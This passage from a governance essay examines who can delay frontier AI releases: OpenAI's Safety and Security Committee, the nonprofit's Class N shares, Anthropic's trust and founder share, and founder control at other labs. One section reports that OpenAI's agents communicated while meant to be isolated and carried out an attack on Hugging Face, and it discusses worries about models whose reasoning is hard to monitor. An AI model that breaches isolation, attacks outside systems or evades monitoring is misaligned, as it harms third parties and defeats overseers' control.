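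In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because both have duties towards charities, and each obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, is the fullest public text of these commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), lists much the same ones. In both, the nonprofit keeps control of the company and can appoint and remove its directors.

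Under the California memorandum, the SSC can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Preparedness Framework tracks only three kinds of capability, so a model could stay below every threshold and the committee could still hold it back over another concern, for instance that it misleads users about what it has done.

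The memorandum also provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions related to safety and security. An approval right differs from a right to halt when the committee does nothing. The committee at Alder, the invented lab, could only halt a launch, so the launch went ahead in a week when the committee did not meet. With an approval right, Alder would have had to wait. If a committee has time to examine only 60% of the releases that need review, the other 40% go ahead under a right to halt and wait under an approval right. The extra protection delays launches, because they depend on when a few people with other jobs are available.

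The strength of the SSC's approval right is unclear. The word "effective" may mean that the committee doesn't formally approve each action, as long as nothing goes ahead against its wishes. The right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and before the restructuring OpenAI had publicly described a power to delay. The contract would presumably clarify this, and California's attorney general is entitled to a copy. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish the relevant language, and points out that the company has never explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

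On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers SSC members when they act for the committee. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation weigh the public purpose against shareholders' returns, so OpenAI's directors have a much narrower task, at least on paper, when they judge whether a model is safe enough.

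However, the rule's wording covers decisions by the company's board and the SSC. Under the Preparedness Framework, "OpenAI Leadership" approves a release before either needs to act. An executive who isn't a director could apparently consider revenue at that stage without breaking the rule. Not For Private Gain reads the obligation more broadly, as applying to safety decisions throughout the company.

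A director who considers only the mission may still favour a risky launch. She could sincerely believe that people lose a great deal when a useful model arrives six months late, or that a less careful developer will get there first. She could vote for the launch on those grounds without mentioning money, and it would be very hard to prove that money had influenced her.

Under the memorandum, the SSC's chair, Kolter, also serves only on the nonprofit's board, not the company's. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, along with anything else they are given about safety. This arrangement is meant to keep him as informed as the directors without giving him their responsibility for the business.

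Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, however, described the arrangement as unusual in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) and said that it envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

Both could be right, because the main difference is who can take the powers away. Until October 2025, the board that gave the SSC its authority could presumably have withdrawn it. OpenAI has now promised California that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. Because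 this requires only notice, smaller changes may be possible without California's agreement, but abolishing the power to halt releases would probably breach the memorandum.

### Two formal requests for delay

For some time, outsiders could not tell whether the SSC had ever used its power. O'Brien asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had halted a release or required changes to one, and Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He testified that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

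By the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, for whom an unused power to stop is only a claim, this testimony is strong evidence of the committee's authority. It is weaker than it may sound, however, because Kolter spoke of requesting delays, which the memorandum lets the committee require, and nobody resisted, so the committee never had to insist. The company may have agreed because it knew it would lose an argument with the SSC, or because the delays were short and caused little disruption. In the second case, the same executives might fight a request that threatened a major launch. The passages quoted in Not For Private Gain don't include the names of the models or the length of the delays, so they don't help to decide between these explanations.

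The informal delays may be the better evidence of the committee's influence. When the SSC delays a release to ask for more data, it appears to be demanding what Aghion and Tirole call hard information before it approves the model. Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that the committee routinely examines at least some models, which fits an approval right better than an emergency power to halt. But asking for data helps only if the committee knows what to ask for, and the company's own staff produce most of the answers.

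Both formal requests came before the summer of 2026, so neither concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out to selected customers on 3 September. The SSC evidently did not halt that release. If the committee's approval right covers launches and works as the memorandum describes, the committee must also have cleared Astra in some form, perhaps with conditions.

On the launch call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that safety had to become the company's top priority. Pachocki, who had left the SSC long before, added that OpenAI had to be willing to slow down when it was not confident enough in safety. The article, an AFP report, does not mention the committee. A reader would probably conclude that Brockman and Pachocki had made the decision, and they may well have made the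 first decision.

The SSC can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but it cannot make the company release one. Executives can hold back a model that the SSC has cleared, or never submit a model to the committee at all, as may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Anyone who wants to delay a launch can therefore appeal to at least two groups, leadership and the committee, while a launch needs the support of both.

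### Paul Christiano and the second seat

Six days after the Astra rollout began, Paul Christiano published a statement on his decision to join the SSC and the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models. According to the Foundation, he attends meetings of the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

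According to a note in the Foundation's announcement, Christiano, as a Senior Technical Advisor, will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. The note almost certainly refers to his government work, because that is his title at CAISI and the same recusal on the SSC would exclude him from all of the committee's work.

His appointment bears on a deadline in the 2025 agreements. By late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, the nonprofit needed a second director who, like Kolter, did not also serve on the company's board. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince as directors in July, but they joined both boards.

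As Delaware summarises the requirement, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, must stay off the company's board. Christiano clearly meets it, and his observer status shouldn't disqualify him, because the agreements also give Kolter observation rights yet treat him as serving only on the nonprofit's board.

California's text differs slightly, requiring "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director (in addition to the SSC Chair)" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, when OpenAI signed the memorandum, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the directors who then sat on both boards should have left the company's board. If it refers to anyone who is a director when the year ends, he qualifies. The parties seem more likely to have meant the looser reading, since it matches Delaware's version. Even Not For Private Gain, which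 is usually critical of OpenAI, described the requirement in September as one further director who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

The choice of reading would still have made a practical difference. Moving an existing director would have reduced the number of people serving on both boards from nine to eight. Appointing Christiano kept that number at nine and enlarged the nonprofit's board from ten to eleven, assuming nobody else left.

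In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano, the new member, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, figures he called subjective. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he mentioned slowing development as one measure open to developers. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every developer "by externally verifiable behavior and results".

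The SSC now has a member who takes the danger very seriously and has the technical background to question what staff tell him. But he has one vote, OpenAI does not publish the committee's votes, and by his own standard his presence should not reassure outsiders much until they can see results.

### What the committee knows and who helps it

The critics' strongest objection is that the committee may have too little time and staff to do its job. Every member of the SSC is a part-time director. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company, although it has hired people to run its grants. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode had already raised staffing in 2025, when he told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about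 Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

Aghion and Tirole's model can illustrate, with invented numbers, how much difference staff might make. If the members, working alone, can form their own view of one release in ten (E = 0.1), while the company's safety teams understand nine in ten (e = 0.9), the committee would decide 10% of cases from its own knowledge and the teams would in effect decide 81% (0.9 × 0.9). With a few full-time analysts and the same formal powers, the committee might reach E = 0.4. It would then decide 40% of cases from its own knowledge, and the teams' share would fall to 54% (0.6 × 0.9). This calculation leaves out the model's prediction that the teams would work a little less hard under closer supervision.

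Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that research and safety are the company's job, and he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Keeping safety research in the company, next to the models, makes sense. But a committee that gets nearly all of its information from the people it supervises will struggle to notice what they have missed.

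The nonprofit can also fix any shortage of analysts at the SSC. The memorandum obliges the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. If the SSC lacks analysts, either its members have not asked for them or the nonprofit's board has not insisted on them.

That board shares most of its members with the company board it would have to press. Before Christiano arrived, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, with Kolter the only exception. Three of the SSC's four members served on both boards. With Christiano, it is probably three of five. Not For Private Gain also reports that six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo is the only one of the six on the SSC, and his company's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major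 OpenAI customer.

The agreements deal with directors who sit on both boards mainly by defining their duties. Since directors may consider only the mission in safety matters, someone on both boards should reach the same answer on either, and the memorandum requires annual training for such directors on their duties to each. The difficulty is in first deciding whether a question is a safety matter, because a launch date, for example, is usually both a safety decision and a commercial one. A director who classes it as commercial may consider revenue again, and a director with duties to the company has some reason to class it that way.

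The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the question of what the SSC knows in practice. Not For Private Gain reports that in May a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating with one another when they should have been isolated, but did not understand the significance. Other staff saw warning signs in June and early July. The company did not realise that its own agents had carried out the attack until about a week afterwards, so the SSC could hardly have known about the attack sooner. It is not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier signs.

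This record is consistent with two different failures. If nobody told the SSC, its powers were irrelevant, and the remedy is a rule on which incidents staff must report to it. If somebody did and the committee let the tests continue, the remedy is different members or better advice. The warnings may also have looked too minor for a board committee at the time. Few people would expect directors to approve every restart of a test, and the agents' first messages puzzled even the engineers who found them.

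OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. Not For Private Gain calls this appropriate, and such oversight is a safety committee's job. But it is a little awkward if the investigation should also cover what the committee itself knew. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation in August, but it examined the agents' behaviour. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose what the SSC was told before the attack and what it did in response. California's attorney general may get some of this information through the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in November over what he called a loss of control.

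OpenAI's fullest recent reply on process is its November 2026 post on frontier risk management. It describes successive layers of protection, starting with isolated environments for models in research and adding alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards against misuse as more people gain access. OpenAI writes that determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, and this loose wording is a potential problem for the SSC too. The committee depends on others to raise matters with it, so if a decision can bypass the SAG, the directors may receive it without an independent recommendation or not hear of it in time. OpenAI may have good reasons to spare its senior advisers the routine cases, but the SSC would then need another way to learn which cases staff had treated as routine.

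### A letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, three safety and alignment employees addressed an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they chose these three bodies because "you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". All three had worked on safety for years. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

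In their letter, the three do not allege that OpenAI dismissed them for raising safety concerns, and they mostly respond to other accusations. They deny leaking information to the press about models whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and they believe their dealings with outside organisations were part of their jobs. They write that Korbak was working on an unprecedented investigation while the company was still developing its rules for it. Balesni had discussed his outside work with board members and senior executives. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

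This is one side's account of a personnel dispute, and OpenAI may know things that would change a reader's judgment of it. An employer can have legitimate reasons to dismiss someone who shares confidential material, even if that person works on safety and means well. The three also acknowledge that some internal policies were still developing at the time, which makes it harder for an outsider to judge whether anyone broke them.

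The dismissals matter to the SSC whoever is right about them. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it promised regular contact between the SSC and representatives of the safety and security teams, which is the committee's main source of information besides the executives. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the committee will hear less and will have trouble noticing, because employees who are afraid to speak look much the same to the board as employees who have no concerns.

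It is less clear what the SSC could have done about the dismissal of three safety researchers. Its published powers concern releases and the company's safety and security "processes and practices". If the dismissals count as a company action relating to safety, the SSC's approval right might cover them, but they might equally be an ordinary employment matter for management. This depends on the unpublished contract, so the three may have appealed to a body with no authority over their dismissal.

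They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor what its most advanced models are thinking, to let safety staff speak openly with outside researchers under clear rules, and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They did not ask for their jobs back. On monitoring, they wrote that OpenAI and its competitors should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability for as long as safety depends on it. The SSC might be able to act on that request without management's help by making monitorability a condition of release.

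OpenAI partly met the first request in November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). METR's inclusion addresses one concern raised in the letter, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end their collaboration. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord it signed that autumn, so it is hard to say whether the letter, or the committee that received it, influenced them.

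## Boards, trusts and owners who choose the decision-makers

Most boards and shareholders choose the people who make release decisions but have no say over a particular model themselves. Whoever can appoint and remove a company's directors can replace its chief executive through them, and so has indirect authority over releases. A nonprofit holds this power at OpenAI, and founders hold it at Google, Meta and xAI. At Anthropic, a trust shares it with the founders.

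### Why removal is slow and blunt

Suppose a trust can elect the directors of Alder, the invented lab, and the trustees learn on Monday of a launch planned for Friday. They cannot cancel it themselves, but they can ask the directors to step in. If the directors refuse, the trustees can remove them, find replacements and wait for the new board to meet. The new board can then order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, in which case it needs a successor who shares its view of the model. Even if each step takes only a few days, the model will be on sale long before the last one.

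Removing a chief executive also does damage, so trustees will rarely do it over one launch. For example, if they expect a launch to do 40 units of harm, and dismissing her would do 100 units through lost staff, customers and time, then removing her over that launch alone would do more harm than it prevented. If they expect her to make two more decisions that are just as bad, the harm from her decisions comes to 120 units and removal is justified. The power to remove her therefore works better against a pattern of bad judgment than against a single mistake. This is a serious weakness when the mistake is irreversible, as when a lab publishes a model's weights.

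Trustees can influence a launch without removing anyone. A chief executive who fears for her job may not propose it, and directors whom the trustees chose for their caution may delay it without being asked.

### The OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company through a special class of stock called Class N. Not For Private Gain describes this stock as carrying "the sole power to appoint and the power to remove" the company's directors. The word "sole" applies only to appointment, so other shareholders may also be able to remove a director, but only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

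The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, amends its governance guidelines, or sells or merges material assets. It needs the same approval to issue more Class N shares, create another kind of stock that votes on directors, or amend its charter in a way that harms the Foundation. Without these protections, the company could create a new class of stock with more votes, and the Foundation would keep its shares but lose its control over who becomes a director.

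The Foundation's only direct power over releases is the veto held by its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Otherwise it has to work through the company's directors, and most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board. To replace that board over a launch, the Foundation's directors would have to remove themselves or colleagues who serve with them on both boards.

OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the sale. New investors could not remove the Foundation's Class N rights without its consent and 21 days' notice. The more likely danger is that the Foundation will agree to weaker rights because bankers tell it the shares would then sell for more.

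### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is meant to have five members, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It holds a special class of stock, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents this stock as Anthropic's main addition to the ordinary public benefit corporation. Class T lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors, a number that was to grow to a majority. The stock pays nothing and generally has no vote on other shareholder matters.

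Anthropic has confirmed that its trust gained a majority on the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust had then appointed four of the seven directors. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by the pseudonymous forum writer loops. That left three directors appointed by the trust (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell) and three elected by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi).

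Under Anthropic's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke board ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided an evenly split vote on a launch that autumn, even though the trust was entitled to a majority of seats. The trust could have prevented a tie by filling its empty seat. It was still entitled to four of the seven seats when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

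The listing gave Anthropic's founders new voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the share sale, describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Founder LLC holds the share. Each of the seven founders who remains has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can direct all 50.1%.

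The founders hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, the kind the public can buy, including some options. That is roughly an eighth of the shares outstanding at the offer price. Class F shares have no economic value, and their share of the vote does not shrink when the company issues more stock. The founders could therefore give away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do, and keep their majority. Public investors cannot outvote the founders or the trust. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no ordinary votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares.

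Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, are both founders of Anthropic. If Kaplan still holds that post, the two executives who approve the company's deployment plans also help elect three of the directors who supervise them. The other five founders could outvote them, but all seven have worked together for years.

The trust has little part in any particular release. Announcing a new trustee in January, Anthropic (2026) described the trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and management. However, a decision that rests heavily on marginal risk needs the trust's approval as well as the board's. The company must also warn the trust before certain other steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops suggests the warning is meant to give the trust time to intervene through its directors. Narasimhan and Liddell make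 up the board's safety and risk committee, but the Responsible Scaling Policy does not give that committee a veto like the SSC's.

Stockholders may be able to change the trust. When Anthropic announced it in 2023, the company described a failsafe that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained seats. Loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

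The founders' new share could matter a great deal, depending on how the failsafe counts votes. If Class F counts at its usual weight, any supermajority must include the founders and some other shareholders. With a threshold of 75%, for example, the founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the remaining votes. If the failsafe leaves Class F out, the large investors have more influence and the founders much less.

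Anthropic has also planned for a time when most founders have gone and Class F no longer exists. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors would then serve three-year terms in three groups, so that a hostile buyer could not replace them all in one election. If someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of Class T, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

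### Founders at Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no separate owners. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, have long held most of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. In principle they could replace the board, which could replace Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who could replace Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. This power is remote from individual launch decisions, and neither founder has a published role in approving a model.

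Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds a majority of the votes. An investor who objects to a release can put a proposal to the annual meeting, but Zuckerberg can defeat it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the concerns. Pressure from outside the company, rather than from its shareholders, led to the agreement.

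SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. It went public that June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. Anyone who wants xAI to delay a model therefore has to persuade Musk or someone he listens to.

The comparison in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* is fair for shareholder votes but not for the board. Anthropic's founders control only a minority of the board seats, and no single founder controls that minority.

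Founder control can help or harm safety. A founder with control can hold back a profitable model, or release a dangerous one, without worrying that investors will replace him. The outcome therefore depends heavily on his judgment and on what his staff tell him.

| Lab | Who elects the directors | What could end that power | Stated role in a particular release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, through Class N | A change that the Foundation itself approves | Yes, through the SSC |
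| Anthropic, trust | LTBT elects four of seven, through Class T (three seats filled on 7 October 2026) | A stockholder supermajority, under the terms announced in 2023 | Approval, with the board, if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Anthropic, founders | Founder LLC controls the vote on the other three, through Class F | The departure of most founders | None as shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, chiefly Page and Brin | Sale or conversion of enough of their shares | None as shareholders |
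| Meta | Shareholders, chiefly Zuckerberg | Sale or conversion of enough of his shares | None as a shareholder, but he is chief executive |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, chiefly Musk | Loss of his voting control | None as a shareholder, but he is SpaceX's chief executive |

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that it had lost confidence in him. The six-member board was split, with Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, on one side and Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner on the other.

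The four directors had the legal power to remove Altman. They sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and a nonprofit has no shareholders to vote directors out. A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Staff and investors had no right to reverse the decision. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had contractual rights but no vote on the board.

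*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what happened after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman but wanted to keep him as president, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. By the following day, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On 19 November, the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

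Microsoft announced on 20 November that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Murati's name came first on the letter, and the signatories also included Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal.

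Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it, and the other directors left. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, a concession the old board won in return for giving way.

The directors kept their formal authority throughout and could lawfully have refused. But Microsoft had offered almost the whole staff the same work with the same colleagues, which made their threat to resign much more credible. If the directors had refused, they might have been left in charge of about thirty people while everyone else built similar models at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. Even a director who cared only about safety would therefore have had little reason to refuse.

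The episode is weak evidence that a board cannot stop an AI company from releasing a model, though it is often used as proof. The board was not trying to stop a release, and few employees would threaten to leave because it had delayed a model for a month. One source that Fan and Nguyen cite described a culture clash between Altman and Brockman, who favoured commercial products, and Sutskever and his allies, who favoured the nonprofit mission. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

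### How the board learned about ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that it learned of the launch on Twitter. She gave this as one example of how Altman had kept the directors from doing their job.

The company did not directly answer her on this point. Taylor, by then its chairman, said he was disappointed that she kept raising these issues and cited the WilmerHale review. He and Summers later wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection but declined to go through it point by point.

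Taylor and Summers' explanation makes the failure to tell the board easier to understand, because staff who saw the launch as a new interface for an old model would have had little reason to call a board meeting. But opening an old model to many more people can change the risk it poses, and ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users in two months, according to Fan and Nguyen. A rule requiring staff to tell the board about new models would not have covered the launch, and a rule about large expansions of access would have covered it only if somebody had foreseen the demand.

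OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 lists nine directors, including Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who ran the company or its research and presumably knew about the launch in advance. Toner's complaint is therefore best understood as being about the outside directors, whose job was to check the executives. They could have dismissed Altman before or after the launch, but they could not have questioned the launch beforehand without knowing about it.

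### Whether trusts and nonprofit parents are powerless

Critics often conclude from this history that bodies such as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust have no real power over releases. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. These bodies can only choose directors and cannot decide on a model.
2. They learn about a dangerous release too late, because the company controls what they know.
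3. Owners can rewrite the arrangement if it becomes inconvenient.
4. If a body uses its power anyway, staff and investors will force it to back down.

OpenAI's Foundation can do more than choose directors, because its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has formally requested two delays. Anthropic's trust is closer to having only that power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei and must act through its seats on the board. Four of the seven directors could arguably order a delay by an ordinary vote without dismissing anybody, but the trust cannot instruct them. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh stockholders' interests, so a director elected by the trust may conscientiously vote for a launch that the trustees dislike.

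The critics make a stronger case about information. The ChatGPT launch and the lack of any known oversight staff at the OpenAI Foundation both support it. Anthropic's trust usually sees a Risk Report only after the executives have approved it.

Whether owners can rewrite the rules depends on the company. OpenAI's investors cannot remove the Foundation's Class N rights without the Foundation's consent, while Anthropic's stockholders apparently can change the trust if enough of them agree. This is a weakness, but if nobody could amend the trust, nobody could correct trustees who became careless or wrong about AI, because they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic says it planned for such changes to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". How easily stockholders could use that flexibility to weaken the trust depends largely on the size of the required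 majority.

The fourth premise relies almost entirely on the events at OpenAI in November 2023. Defenders can reasonably say that the board handled Sam Altman's dismissal badly. It gave staff hardly any explanation, and its first interim chief executive turned against the decision within days. A board that publicly explained its decision in detail and had a respected successor might have kept many more employees.

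Even a well-prepared board would find it difficult to dismiss a founder of Anthropic. The seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since, so a trust that dismissed one might lose all seven. Many employees also own listed shares, whose price would probably fall. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than four times the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A prolonged crisis could soon make those payments difficult.

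Critics are probably right that neither OpenAI's Foundation nor Anthropic's trust could easily dismiss a popular chief executive, but they go too far in concluding that neither could delay a model. The Foundation has a committee for this purpose. Anthropic could afford a delay of a few weeks, since it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but its trust would usually have to rely on directors who agreed with it. The trust's choice of directors, and its slowness to fill the fourth seat, therefore matter more than its power to remove directors.

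Such a trust has no track record yet in a listed company. Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast with the law professor Roberto Tallarita, Frazier (2026) also treats the structure as an experiment.

### A board safety committee required by law

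Fan and Nguyen are sceptical of special structures and would rather change the law for everyone. They argue that OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit and a business was ineffective, and they cite the safety staff who left over their concerns. These included Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control highly capable AI and resigned in May 2024. The departures show that these people had lost an argument inside the company, but are weaker evidence that the structure was ineffective, because researchers also leave conventional companies when management ignores them.

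They propose that state corporate law require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and AI safety experts, drawn from universities, AI labs and the private sector. The committee would consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and set up a system for holding management to the framework. To help companies find members, the venture capital industry's trade association might publish a list of willing researchers.

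Fan and Nguyen compare this to the audit, compensation and nominating committees of listed companies. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the federal regulation they cite mostly requires companies to disclose whether they have such committees and whether the members are independent. Stock exchanges set further requirements but grant exemptions. Nasdaq, for example, treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. Legislators drafting a law on safety committees would need to decide whether controlled companies could opt out in the same way, since nearly all the leading labs have a controlling owner or body.

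The proposed committee would also have less power over a release than the SSC. It would recommend and audit, but Fan and Nguyen do not give it the right to halt a launch, so the full board or the chief executive could proceed over its objections. They describe its purpose partly in terms of risks to the corporation and benefits to shareholders, which leaves out harm to people with no stake in the company. Legislators could fix both problems by adding a veto and a duty to the public, but companies would then have a stronger reason to incorporate in a state without the rule.

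The proposed law would help most at a company with no such committee, and it would at least give safety staff a known group of directors to approach. Anthropic would have to change its current committee, because it has two members and neither is an AI safety researcher. The law would change less at a company like Meta, where the chief executive whom the committee would have to restrain also controls the election of directors as a shareholder.

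## Partners and outside evaluators with contractual rights

Outsiders can gain a role in a lab's release decisions by contract. Microsoft once shared a review board with OpenAI, cloud companies choose which models they sell, and in November 2026 four research organisations agreed terms for examining OpenAI's models from inside the company. Under the terms that are public, none of them can currently stop a lab from releasing a model.

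### What a contract can give an outsider

Suppose Alder, the invented lab, signs contracts with a business partner, a testing organisation, an investor and a cloud company, giving each a different right.

| Contractual right | What its holder can do | What Alder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | Refuse consent to a release that the contract covers | Release models outside the contract's scope, or break the contract and pay for it |
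| Access for testing | Examine the model and report the results | Launch before the tests finish, or despite them |
| Information | Learn about a planned launch or a test result | Launch as planned |
| Control over its own distribution | Keep the model off its own service | Sell the model directly or through someone else |

Joint approval comes closest to a veto, but its strength depends on the penalty for ignoring it. A court might order Alder to wait, though American courts more often award money for a broken contract. If launching a month early is worth $50 million to Alder and the partner can prove losses of $20 million, Alder is still $30 million better off launching early after paying damages. People whom the model might harm are not parties to the contract, so this calculation excludes their losses. The partner can also give up its right in exchange for a lower price.

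A right to information is most useful to someone who also has the power to act on what they learn, such as an investor with enough votes to replace a director.

### The Deployment Safety Board

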